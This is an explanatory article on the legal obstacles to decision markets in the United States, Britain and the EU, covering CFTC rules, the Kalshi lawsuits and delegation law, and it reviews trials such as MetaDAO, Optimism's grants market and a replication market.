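The Commodity Exchange Act gives the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) exclusive authority over futures and swaps on the exchanges it registers. A swap includes any contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". According to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), anyone who offers such contracts to the public must do so on a registered exchange.

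The exchange can certify that a contract complies with the law and open trading on the next business day, without needing approval for each contract. But it may list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate. This rule could exclude a binding market, because anyone who moves the price there may also change the vote that determines which bets stand.

A bet on commuting times may not be a swap. In 2008, two years before Congress wrote the present definition, the CFTC gave the hours Americans spend in traffic as an example of a measure that doesn't quantify any commercial activity. On 2 October 2026 a federal judge in Chicago found that some sports contracts are probably swaps, but required the link to an economic consequence to be "concrete and material", according to Legal 500's *Illinois Ruling Suggests States Can Still Tax Prediction Markets, But Design Matters* (2026). The council's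 vote would probably meet that standard, because a yes vote means paying someone to build the lanes, but a fall in the average commute from 40.1 to 39.9 minutes might not. The organisers could choose a financial measure, such as the bus company's fare revenue, but residents care less about that.

The CFTC wants to settle the question with a new rule. In October it took licensed sportsbooks out of the definition of a swap and proposed to write event contracts into it (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the aim as preventing states from regulating sports, politics and culture contracts. The rule may not achieve this, because since 2024 American judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

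### Contracts the agency can ban

In 2010 Congress let the CFTC ban event contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2012 the agency used this power to stop an exchange called Nadex from listing contracts on elections. It argued that betting on an election was gaming, and that the economic effects of an election were too unpredictable for anyone to use the contracts as insurance. In 2023 it banned Kalshi's contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. It gave similar reasons, and added that many states prohibit betting on elections.

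Kalshi sued. In September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity and cancelled the ban. She didn't consider whether the contracts were contrary to the public interest. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025. The ruling helps decision markets, since it is hard to call a bet on a council vote gaming if a bet on control of the Senate isn't, but other courts don't have to follow a district judge's decision.

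The agency's own rule, adopted in 2011, still appears to ban outright any contracts about the listed activities. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed replacing it with a review of each contract (Cahill, *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets*, 2026). A contract would "involve" an activity only if its settlement depended on something within that activity, according to Lofchie's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*. The bus-lane contracts would be safe under that test, but some of Hanson's own examples would not. Settlement of his 1996 question about Clinton's re-election would depend on whether a war happened, and settlement of his 1999 question about gun control would depend on the level of crime.

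The CFTC could still allow such contracts after weighing several factors, including how much useful information their prices provide. This is a change from 1996, when, as Hanson recalls in *My Best Idea*, American regulators accepted hedging risks as a reason to allow a market, but not gathering information. The agency now considers the reasoning behind its 2012 ban incorrect.

The CFTC could change its mind again before the bus-lane contracts settle in 2028. In 2024 it proposed rules specifying which event contracts were contrary to the public interest, then withdrew them in February 2026. If it bans a contract after trading has begun, traders' positions are closed out, and a decision market might lose its price just before the vote. Congress may also act. The Senate has approved a bill banning contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and military operations, as well as contracts likely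 to depend on someone's death, according to UA.News' *Суд США разрешил Мэриленду применять закон об азартных играх к Kalshi*, a Russian-language summary of CNBC's reporting.

### The conflict with state gambling law

Many state officials regard event contracts as gambling, whatever the CFTC calls them. Most of the lawsuits concern sports, and the federal appeals courts disagree. National Law Review's *Prediction Markets Overview* explains that the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey. The Ninth Circuit held that a contract on which team wins is a sports bet and probably not a swap. It reasoned that if remote effects on sponsors and local businesses were enough to make a contract a swap, the definition would have no limit. The Sixth Circuit agreed on 25 September 2026, and added that even if the contracts were swaps, federal law would not displace the gambling laws of Ohio and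 Tennessee.

On 17 November the Fourth Circuit ruled two to one for Maryland. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons, according to CBS News' *Kalshi loses appeal to prevent Maryland from enforcing state gambling laws*. Judge Stephanie Thacker thought sports contracts were not swaps. Judge Roger Gregory thought it didn't matter whether they were, because Congress had not clearly taken away the state's power over sports gambling.

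The difference between these reasons matters for a market on bus lanes. If the Supreme Court adopted Thacker's view, policy contracts with a clear economic consequence could still be swaps and keep their federal protection. If it adopted Gregory's, a state might be able to apply its gambling law to them too, if its definition of gambling was broad enough. On 2 September, New Jersey asked the Court to take its case, according to NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). By 9 November three petitions were pending, and Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, thought the Court would have to step in, perhaps within its current term.

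Meanwhile, the states are enforcing their laws. In late October, Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from acting against the company. Utah also named Susquehanna, a trading firm that acts as a market maker, in a separate civil suit. A council that funded an automated market maker in a state with similar laws might face the same claim.

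A federal judge in New York sent the state's case against Kalshi back to state court on 19 November, and the next day the state's lawyers sought an order to halt Kalshi's contracts. The Paypers' *Kalshi faces New York restraining order bid after remand* (2026) reports that the CFTC had told exchanges to keep operating nationwide, although court orders had already led Kalshi to stop operating in several states.

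Unlike a national exchange, which can survive losing one state, a bus-lane market can't work without traders from its own state, because the engineers, drivers and commuters who know the roads live there. The city would also be in a weak position to resist a state prosecution, since its legal powers come from the state.

### Two markets that politicians ended

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, funded the Policy Analysis Market, which never came before a court. Traders would have bet on measures such as political stability, economic growth and military activity in eight Middle Eastern countries, and on how those measures would change with American policy. The organisers planned to register traders from 1 August 2003 and open trading on 1 October.

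On 28 July, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, held a press conference to denounce the project as betting on terrorism. They pointed to a sample screen on its website that listed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day. John Poindexter, the retired admiral whose office at DARPA had sponsored it, soon resigned.

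The sample screen was misleading because most of the planned bets concerned broad national measures. But the senators reasonably objected to the examples themselves, since people planning an assassination can profit from a contract on it. The market was cancelled before anyone could trade, so nobody found out whether its forecasts would have been accurate.

Congress blocked another market in 2010, after the regulator had approved it. That June, the CFTC allowed an exchange to list contracts on the opening-weekend takings of a film called *Takers*. Film studios had raised concerns, but the agency found that people in the industry could use the contracts to manage their risks. A month later Congress excluded box-office receipts from the definition of a commodity, which otherwise excludes only onions, and the contracts never traded.

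A city can learn from both cases by publishing its exact contracts, and any examples, well before trading begins. Road deaths would be a sensible outcome measure for a bus-lane scheme, but opponents could accurately say that the city was taking bets on how many residents would die. Commute time is a safer measure for a first trial.

### Employees, shares and refunds

The law on inside information is strictest for federal officials, who are some of the people a decision market needs most. In February 2026 the CFTC affirmed that it could prosecute people who misappropriate confidential information to trade event contracts, and in April it brought its first such case, according to Katten's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026). Since 2010 federal law has also prohibited employees of federal agencies from using non-public information from their work to trade swaps for personal gain, and in 2012 Congress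 extended the ban to its own members and staff. Moynihan explains in *The (Poly)Market Nobody Knows How to Govern* that the proposed PREDICT Act would go further and bar members of Congress, the president and other executive-branch officials from markets on political events.

These rules conflict with Hanson's advice to let insiders trade so that prices include what the decision maker knows. An engineer who trades on the council's unpublished traffic survey would improve the price but could be prosecuted. The council can avoid the problem by publishing the survey before trading starts, or by asking its engineers to forecast in a separate market that uses points instead of money. Written permission to trade might also help, because misappropriation generally means using information without its owner's consent, but local ethics rules may still forbid public employees to profit from their positions.

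The exchange that wanted to list film contracts had a workable compromise. It allowed studios to trade if they kept confidential information from their traders, but barred employees who compiled the box-office figures from trading. A city could similarly exclude councillors and the staff who run the commute survey, but admit contractors and bus drivers who have no confidential information.

Companies face another obstacle because a contract that depends on a single company's shares may be a security-based swap, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates instead of the CFTC. Jay Clayton, as US Attorney in Manhattan, warned that a contract that pays if a share falls below a certain price could closely resemble one. Hanson's market on dismissing a chief executive would settle on the share price, so it would probably be a security-based swap. Ordinary investors can trade these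 swaps only on a national securities exchange. The CFTC's staff made a similar distinction in 1993, when they let the Iowa Electronic Markets offer political contracts but referred its contracts on company earnings to the SEC.

Refunds are a practical problem on registered exchanges, because the standard event contract there pays $1 or nothing, and a refundable contract needs a third possible result in which everyone gets their money back. The four-contract design avoids this, because each contract pays $1 for one combination of decision and outcome, but it makes trading more expensive. To bet $62 on a short commute if the council says yes, a trader has to buy 100 "adopted, under 40 minutes" contracts and 62 of each "rejected" contract. If the spread adds half a cent to every price, she pays an extra $1.12 for the 224 contracts, compared with 50 cents for 100 refundable ones.

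The design does fit how these exchanges handle deposits, since each buyer pays her largest possible loss at the start. On 23 November 2026 the CFTC adopted permanent reporting rules for certain event contracts of this "fully collateralised" kind, according to CNA's *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*. The first obligations begin 60 days after official publication and others up to a year after, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). An exchange that listed the bus-lane contracts would have to budget for this reporting even if hardly anyone traded them.

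### Choosing among the available forms

Someone who wants to run a decision market in the United States has five main options:

| Form | Legal basis | Cost in participation | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play money, free to enter | Traders stake nothing of value | Little reward for expensive research | Traders can claim only the promised prizes |
| Research exchange | A letter from CFTC staff | Low limits on stakes | Staff can withdraw the letter, and it doesn't bind the states |
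| Internal staff market | Usually points and prizes under the employer's rules | No residents or outside experts | The employer settles disputes |
| Registered exchange | Commodity Exchange Act | Some states block it, and the exchange must want to list the contract | Strongest, with federal supervision and published settlement rules |
| Offshore crypto platform | Foreign law, if any clearly applies | Americans may be unable to trade lawfully | Traders may have no practical way to sue |

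Play money is the easiest option to defend. In its 2023 order against Kalshi, the CFTC described gambling as staking something of value on a game, contest or uncertain event, and people who receive free points stake nothing. The organiser still has to check state rules on prize contests. Play-money markets have often forecast about as well as real-money ones.

The Iowa Electronic Markets have the best-known research exemption, under CFTC letters from 1992 and 1993 that allowed up to 2,000 traders per market and $500 per person. PredictIt, another non-profit exchange, has had a similar letter since 2014. CFTC staff tried to withdraw it in 2022, which led to a long court fight, and issued an amended letter in 2025. A new applicant may find it harder to get one. When the CFTC adopted its reporting rule in November, its chairman, Michael Selig, criticised regulation through "a patchwork of no-action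 letters". He was talking about data reporting, but his remark suggests he may be reluctant to support new exemptions.

An internal market can use confidential material without publishing it, so it suits a company choosing between unreleased products. Katten cites published cases in which such markets beat the company's usual forecasts. For the bus lanes, though, an internal market would leave out the bus company and the residents, and junior staff might hesitate to bet against a scheme their director supports.

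On a registered exchange, the organiser also has to persuade a business to list the question. Katten estimates that sports and crypto make up about 86 to 87% of the market on the largest American exchanges, so the city itself would probably have to pay for a market maker.

Polymarket's history shows the limits of going offshore. It opened in 2020, and less than two years later the CFTC fined it for operating without registration and blocked it from the United States. It then ran abroad for about three years, until it bought a registered American exchange in July 2025 and used that registration to return. Moynihan also describes how Polymarket let bets on a nuclear detonation reach nearly $1 million and then archived the market. A council that wanted to cite a price in a public decision would need a permanent record of it.

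For a first trial, a city would do best to run a free points market with modest prizes, open to staff and residents, and to pay a few engineers separately for any research it needs. It can move to a registered exchange if the Supreme Court clarifies the law and the trial shows that larger stakes would attract information that the points market does not capture.

### Whether the council may follow the price

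A licence to run the market doesn't authorise the council to follow its result. Federal agencies have to explain their decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. In a 1983 case about car safety, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court required an agency to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. A price gap of 7 points could be part of that explanation, but the agency would still need a traffic study and a written reply to answer someone who objects that the scheme will block deliveries to a particular street.

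State law governs city councils, and it often lets elected councillors adopt a general policy without giving detailed reasons. A board that decides on one person's permit usually has to hear that person and base its decision on evidence. A market is therefore easier to use for a citywide bus plan than for one shop's parking space.

Binding markets also raise a delegation problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a scheme in which a private company helped to calculate telephone charges, because the company was subordinate to a federal agency that kept the final decision. An advisory market resembles the second scheme, but a binding one looks more like the first, since private traders with their own interests would decide for everyone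 else.

Legislators can nevertheless make a rule depend on an outside event. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld tobacco regulations that took effect only if two thirds of the growers voted for them. Congress also ties the interest rate on federal student loans to the result of a Treasury auction, so private bidders already influence a public charge through a price. These examples give some support to a law that would list the permitted bus-lane schemes and adopt one when its price gap passed a fixed level. But a court might not accept the comparison, because a Treasury auction supplies one number for a formula that Congress has already chosen, while a decision market would determine the policy itself.

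A lottery is even harder to justify. Federal courts can cancel agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and an agency that rejected a good proposal because of a die roll would invite that charge. Its defence would be stronger if a statute authorised the draw as an experiment and the agency published its reasons beforehand. The staggered scheme, in which ten randomly chosen roads get their lanes first, would be much easier to defend because every road eventually gets them.

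### Britain and the European Union

British law is more permissive about such bets. The Gambling Act 2005 defines betting widely enough to cover almost any uncertain event, and licensed exchanges such as Betfair already offer markets on politics. An exchange could therefore probably list the bus-lane contracts under a gambling licence. A contract on GDP or inflation would be riskier, because in 2019 the financial regulator banned the sale to ordinary consumers of binary options, which are yes-or-no bets on financial measures. Insiders can be prosecuted for cheating, and in 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people over bets on the date of the 2024 general election.

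British public law is stricter about public bodies following a market price. The Local Government Act 1972 allows councils to delegate decisions to committees, officers and other councils, but it doesn't mention markets. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a judge cancelled the housing minister's refusal to allow a gravel quarry because he had in effect left the decision to the agriculture minister. A council that promised to obey a price could lose in court for the same reason, so it would have to treat the price as advice and consider other evidence.

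Each EU member state has its own gambling law, and a licence in one doesn't automatically allow an exchange to operate in another. EU financial law covers some derivatives on "official economic statistics", which would probably include a GDP contract and might include one on an official commuting survey. The EU's markets regulator temporarily banned the sale of binary options to ordinary investors in 2018, and national regulators then adopted their own restrictions. EU institutions must state reasons for their legal acts, and since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 EU courts have limited how much discretion those institutions can delegate to outside bodies. The European Commission could cite a market price in its reasons for a proposal, but it would probably need a treaty change to let the price determine the decision.

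## What the trials so far have shown

Most evidence on how decision markets work in practice comes from researchers and crypto organisations. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson says he has found few organisations willing to run trials because their decisions are usually political, although some have started in the last few years. The table sets out six cases. Only Optimism's trial compared a working market with another way of making the same decision.

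| Trial | Who decided what | Outcome measure | Traders and money | Binding or advisory | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication market, published in 2024 | Researchers chose 26 of 41 experiments to repeat | Whether the repeat found the same effect | 162 social scientists, given $50 each | Binding | 83% succeeded at high prices, 33% at low prices | A survey |
| Iowa, 1996 and 2004 | American parties chose presidential nominees | Share of the vote | Small stakes of real money | Advisory | A rival looked stronger than the eventual nominee | Nothing |
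| Iraq, 2002–03 | The American government decided on war | Oil and share prices | Real money | Advisory | Traders expected war to cut share prices by about 15% | Nothing |
| MetaDAO, since 2023 | Crypto organisations decided on budgets, token sales and closures | Price of the organisation's token | Real money, $2.26 million by early 2025 | Binding, with an override | Dozens of decisions | Nothing |
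| Optimism, 2025 | A crypto organisation gave grants to five of 22 projects | Growth in deposits over 84 days | 430 people with play money | Binding | Picks grew more than the council's, but forecasts were far too high | A grants council |
| VitaDAO simulation, 2025 | Two researchers re-judged ten past proposals | A different measure for each type of proposal | No traders | Neither | Agreement in all ten | The original votes |

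### Choosing which experiments to repeat

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial with the clearest answer, which was run on published research. Many social science findings do not hold up when someone repeats the experiment, but repeating every experiment would cost too much. The researchers therefore asked whether a market could identify the findings that would hold up.

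One trial used 41 experiments that the journal *PNAS* had published between 2015 and 2018, all run on a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each experiment had a contract tied to one of its statistically significant findings. The contract paid out if a repeat of the experiment found a significant effect in the same direction. The 162 traders each started with 100 tokens, worth $50, and together made 4,412 trades.

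Traders knew in advance that the researchers would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between. The random draw gave traders a reason to bet on the middle group too. Each experiment in that group had a 2 in 17 chance (φ) of being drawn, so under the 1/φ weighting, bets on the two drawn counted 8.5 times as much.

With an average of 1,018 participants, compared with 292 in the original studies, the replications had a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the published one.

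| Group | Average final price | Successful repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest prices | 86.6 cents | 10 |
| 2 random picks | about 63 cents | 0 |
| 12 lowest prices | 29.6 cents | 4 |

In the two large groups, the prices were within 4 points of the actual success rates. But with only 12 experiments in each, the true rate could be anywhere from 52% to 98% in the high-priced group and from 10% to 65% in the low-priced one. Prices and results correlated at about 0.5 (*p* = 0.008). The researchers had set a threshold of 0.005 in advance, so they call this only "suggestive evidence".

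Holzmeister and colleagues had also surveyed the forecasters before trading began. The average survey answers had a correlation of 0.48 with the results and a Brier score of 0.202, compared with 0.188 for the market, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market did somewhat better when measured by the average distance between forecast and result. They conclude that a simple poll may be a sensible substitute because it costs less. Even the *p*-value in the original article, which is free, had a correlation of −0.40 with success.

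The result also depends on the definition of success. At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers checked whether each new effect fell within the range predicted from the original experiment. By that test, six of the 12 high-priced experiments failed, but only three of the low-priced ones did. A small original experiment gives such a wide range that almost any repeat falls inside it. This mismatch isn't the traders' mistake, because they had bet on the other definition. But a funder that used the second definition in its contracts would have needed very different prices.

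For a council, the trial's most important limit is that repeating an experiment doesn't change whether its finding is true. Traders bet on 41 experiments, 26 of which would be repeated, and each experiment needed only one price, for what a repeat would show. The bus-lane council needs to compare forecasts for two possible futures, one of which its own decision will prevent. The trial does show that traders can forecast well when prices determine which bets settle. Earlier replication markets had not tested this because their organisers fixed the list of experiments in advance.

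### Presidential nominees and a war

The Iowa Electronic Markets came closer to a policy question, because the choice of nominee can change who wins an election. Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz, of the University of Iowa, argued in 2003 that a party could use prices from such markets when choosing its candidate.

For the 2004 election, the exchange offered a pair of contracts on each Democratic candidate. If the party nominated John Edwards, one contract paid his share of the two-party vote, in dollars, and the other paid George W. Bush's share. If the party chose someone else, both paid nothing. In late January the two contracts cost about 8.2 and 6.6 cents. Together they would be worth $1 if Edwards won the nomination, so their total price of 14.8 cents implied a 15% chance of that. Dividing 8.2 by 14.8 gives about 55%, the share of the vote that traders expected him to win if nominated. The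 same calculation gives about 50% for the favourite, John Kerry.

A delegate who switched to Edwards because of this would be assuming that his nomination revealed nothing new about him or Kerry. But his nomination had only a 15% chance, and was likely mainly if he turned out to be an unusually good campaigner or if something went badly wrong for Kerry. The 55% therefore describes Edwards after an upset, and a party that simply handed him the nomination might have done worse. The Democrats nominated Kerry, who won just under 49% of the two-party vote, so his price was nearly right, but Edwards's price could not be checked because he was not the nominee.

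Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, with Andrew Leigh, estimated what a war would do to the economy. Without conditional contracts to use, they compared financial markets with the price of a TradeSports bet that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power by the end of June. When the chance of his removal rose by 10 percentage points, oil rose by about $1 a barrel and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1.5%. At that rate, going from no chance of war to certainty would lower the index by about 15%. Oil futures prices suggested that the rise in oil prices would be brief.

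Like the calculation for the Maine Senate race, this one depends on several assumptions. It assumes that the TradeSports price tracked the chance of war, although the bet would also have paid if Saddam had gone into exile. It also assumes that nothing else moved both prices. News that Iraq was hiding weapons, for example, might have made war more likely and also frightened investors directly. Finally, it assumes that each 10-point step had the same effect.

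In mid-March, as war became certain, shares rose and oil prices fell, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The estimate may still have been right about what investors feared in February, because in March they may have been reacting to news that the war would probably be short rather than to news that it would happen. The study came out before the invasion, so officials could have used it, but it covered only the war's cost to investors.

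### MetaDAO

MetaDAO has run binding markets on the Solana blockchain since November 2023. It is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that holds money and makes decisions through software on a blockchain. It started with 10,000 tokens in circulation, almost all given to 94 people, and now also runs markets for other projects.

Proposals pass or fail on conditional prices of the organisation's own token. For a proposal to pass, the average if-adopted price over the trading period must be at least 3% above the if-rejected price, according to Bankless' *The beauty of futarchy*. This avoids waiting for a survey, but there is no later date when anyone compares the forecast with a result. After the vote, traders hold tokens whose price moves for many reasons besides the proposal.

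Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 62 decisions across nine organisations by early 2025. Galaxy is an investment firm, but anyone can recount the trades because they are on a public blockchain. From May 2024, when MetaDAO introduced a new version of its software, traders made 10,318 trades worth $2.26 million, or about $219 a trade and $54,000 a proposal across both branches. Several organisations kept their ordinary votes alongside the markets, which may have reduced participation.

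Trading has been very uneven since then. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* gives a trading volume on proposals of $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and $3.6 million in the fourth. In between, MetaDAO introduced an automated market maker that moves part of a token's ordinary trading pool into its decision markets, and the number of projects launched under futarchy grew from two to eight.

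Galaxy's count doesn't separate approvals from rejections, but one rejection shows that the markets can block a deal that would hurt existing token holders. Two venture capital firms would have bought about 1.47 million new MetaDAO tokens for $6 million, 30 to 40% below the market price, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. The discount would have given the firms roughly $2.6 million to $4 million at the expense of existing holders. MetaDAO's founders wanted the money to keep the organisation going and perhaps hire staff, but the market rejected the deal. In October 2025, another proposal passed that allowed sales of up to 2 million tokens, with every transaction made public within 24 hours. Those sales raised $10 million.

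Traders needed little foresight to reject the discounted sale, because selling something for two thirds of its price lowers the value of what remains. Several of MetaDAO's other well-known decisions are also about how to divide existing assets. In March 2024 a proposal destroyed 970,000 of the 990,000 tokens in the treasury. This was probably the token burn that passed against the team's wishes, according to Bankless. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's futarchy just executed its first onchain take private* describes a buyout in which holders of a project's tokens could exchange them for 15 cents each if the buyer's side supplied the money within a week. In such cases, anyone can calculate roughly what one of the two prices will be.

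The largest dispute so far, over the company Ranger Finance, was partly of this kind. On 3 March 2026, holders of its token proposed to close its treasury and share out the money. They accused Ranger of misstating its 2025 revenue to attract investors. The proposal passed after three days of trading, and $5.04 million was taken from the treasury and trading pools for distribution, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance liquidation divides opinions on futarchic markets*. Supporters thought this protected investors from a team that was wasting their money. Critics replied that the markets let poorly informed people produce a bad result.

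Ranger later shut down. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance winds down* (2026) reports that the company blamed the liquidation for disrupting its plans for staff, suppliers and growth, and that a theft from another project, Drift, then forced it to close. This doesn't show whether token holders saved $5 million from a failing business or ruined one that would have recovered. The token price also reflected the harm of closure to staff and suppliers only where it affected the holders.

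Some decisions did require a forecast. MetaDAO's markets approved a budget of up to $240,000 a month for the company that develops its software, so traders had to judge whether the work would add more value than it cost. They also approved paying Hanson as an adviser. He receives 0.1% of the token supply over two years, which was worth about $100,000 at $5 a token after a later 1,000-for-1 split. He therefore no longer assesses crypto trials as an outsider.

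The markets' authority is also limited. Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, a disclosure based on MetaDAO's own filing, says that all decisions go through futarchy, but also that a small group of keyholders, directed by the development company, can upgrade the software and remove or cancel proposals. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually. Until then, the keyholders are something like the trusted gatekeeper discussed in connection with manipulation, but without a published list of grounds for rejecting proposals.

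The evidence on manipulation is weak. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, a summary of a podcast, credits the markets with rejecting several adversarial proposals among the first 15. But a proposal can fail because it is bad, even if nobody tried to manipulate the market. To show that traders defeated an attack, a researcher would have to identify purchases by someone who stood to gain from the proposal and show that others sold to them until the price fell back. The blockchain records should make that possible, and would also show how much the attacker lost.

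Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* reports that MetaDAO's revenue fell from $2.52 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $556,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the fourth-quarter revenue came from trading fees after a run of new token launches. Blockworks' *Ranger’s ICO starts today, and MetaDAO eyes a reset* describes an approved proposal to move about 90% of the liquidity in MetaDAO's own token into the new market maker. That should deepen MetaDAO's decision markets, but a project with few launches and little trading will still have thin markets.

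### Optimism's grants

Optimism, which develops software for blockchains, announced a trial to test whether futarchy would allocate grants better than its existing Grants Council. The council and the traders in the market each chose five projects from the same 22, and each chosen project was to receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens.

Traders forecast how much a project's "total value locked" would grow between 20 March and 12 June 2025 if the project received a grant. This measure is the dollar value of what users have deposited in the project, counted here across a group of connected blockchains called the Superchain. Traders used play tokens, and the best forecasters received real OP tokens. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people made 5,898 trades, after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots, about nine in ten of the accounts that signed up.

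| Project | Forecast growth | Traders' rank | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | Below 10 |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 |
| Reservoir Protocol | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 |

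The traders' five projects gained about $32.5 million more than the council's five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind Reservoir. If a single council member had scored Balancer & Beets slightly higher, much of the market's advantage would have disappeared. The traders picked the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer chosen by either side. Optimism suggests that traders may be more willing than a committee to back risky projects. But the two sides differed on only three picks each, so chance could explain the results just as well.

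The forecasts were poor. Traders predicted that their five picks would gain $239 million in total, but a council member who replied to the findings put the actual figure at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the favourite, gained nothing. Some participants had apparently confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself with the use of its token in other projects, which the measure didn't count.

Optimism offers several explanations. Players had nothing to lose, so they had no reason to avoid inflated forecasts, and projects could bid up their own forecasts to improve their chances of a grant. The starting amount of 50 million play tokens may also have led players to treat figures near $50 million as normal, since the top ten forecasts all fell between $37 million and $59 million. Errors that affect every project equally don't change a ranking, but these forecasts were so close together that small uneven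 errors could. The forecasts for the fifth and sixth projects were about $36,000 apart, while the average error among the winners was more than $40 million.

Traders forecast how much each project would grow *with* a grant but not how much it would grow without one, so even perfect forecasts would not have shown what difference a grant would make. Suppose one project will gain $50 million whether or not it gets a grant, while another will gain $30 million with a grant and $10 million without. The rule funds the first, where the grant achieves nothing, instead of the second, where it would add $20 million. Using the if-adopted price without the if-rejected price favours projects that are already growing.

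Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later estimated the effect of the grants by comparing projects just above the cut-off with those just below it. At first the grants seemed to help. After the analysts adjusted for each project's growth rate since December, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. With five funded projects and 17 unfunded ones, the analysis could easily have missed a modest real effect.

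The comparison with the council is also disputed. The council member complained that the council had received little more than a list of names, and had left some voting slots blank. Two of its choices apparently couldn't have gained any deposits under the official measure. *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* repeats the complaint that the trial made the council predict like traders without knowing how projects would spend the grants. Optimism's staff answered that the council had been free to run its usual application process. Either way, the council didn't use its usual skills of finding projects and negotiating how they will use the money. The critic suggested comparing the traders' picks with a random selection of projects instead, which would at least show whether the traders did better than chance.

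He also pointed out that the dollar had fallen by about 10% against the euro since the market opened. The dollar value of deposits in a crypto project can change even when nobody deposits or withdraws a coin, so measuring deposits in coins would remove some of the noise. For a second round, Optimism recommends real money, longer periods, more projects and a measure less exposed to outside events. Uniswap, a crypto exchange that helped with the trial, planned a version with real money.

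### Ten old votes without a market

VitaDAO funds research on ageing. In *Futarchy in decentralized science*, Weidener and Shilina asked whether futarchy would have made the same choices as VitaDAO's members. For each of ten past proposals, they assigned one expected result if it passed and another if it failed, then chose the option with the higher result. All ten choices matched VitaDAO's decisions.

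The two researchers assigned the values themselves, without any trading, when they already knew the votes and the results. For proposals that had passed, the "pass" value was usually what had actually happened. A plan to create new tokens had led to a $4 million fundraising round, which they compared with an estimated $0.5 million if the plan had failed. They gave a plan to fund a company, Fission Pharma, a 1 for passing, because the company came into being, and a 0 for failing. Those scores make the plan look like an obvious choice, but members had approved it with only 51.6% of the vote.

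All four proposals that the article describes in detail had passed, so approving every proposal would have matched those decisions too. The researchers included only proposals with documented outcomes, which are easier to find when a project went ahead. VitaDAO rejected seven of its 26 proposals between January 2024 and April 2025, and a test of futarchy would need to include rejected proposals like those.

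Weidener and Shilina checked whether the agreement held when they changed the "fail" values by 20% in either direction. Fission Pharma's "fail" value was zero, so a percentage change couldn't alter that verdict. In the fundraising case, the alternative would have had to be eight times as good to change the choice. The researchers describe the exercise as an exploratory heuristic, not a validation of markets. But it shows that some proposals have results clear enough to settle a contract, which is useful to know before starting a trial.

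### Predicting a judge

In some recent trials, traders predict what a person or committee will conclude. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* describes one in which traders bet real money on how one man, Clément, would rate films. The company opened 16 markets and settled five on his verified ratings. The method is meant for cases where expert judgement is expensive and there are many items to judge. An expert judges a small random sample, without traders knowing beforehand which items it will contain, and the market prices stand in for the expert's judgement on the rest.

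A city could use this for small decisions, such as hundreds of requests for pedestrian crossings. A respected engineer would study 20 in depth, and the market prices would predict her verdict on the others. The predictions are easy to test, because she can study a few more requests and compare her verdicts with the prices. But, as with proxy forecasts, such a market can be no better than the person it predicts.

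The organisers of a trial at Filecoin, a data-storage network, ran two markets on a grants round, one on which projects would be in the top tenth for funding and one on which would be in the bottom tenth. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* reports more trading on the top group than on the bottom one. Although the organisers call this a futarchy experiment, the bets settled on how much money each project received. Traders could therefore do well by knowing what the judges liked, regardless of what the projects later achieved.

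Company markets on sales or launch dates also provide limited evidence. They can accurately forecast how a firm's plans will turn out without showing which plan it should adopt. The Policy Analysis Market, a government project, never opened for trading.

### A trial that could settle the question

No trial has measured whether decisions turned out better than they would have without the market. To measure this, an organisation would have to make many similar decisions, randomly assigning some to the market and the rest to the usual officials.

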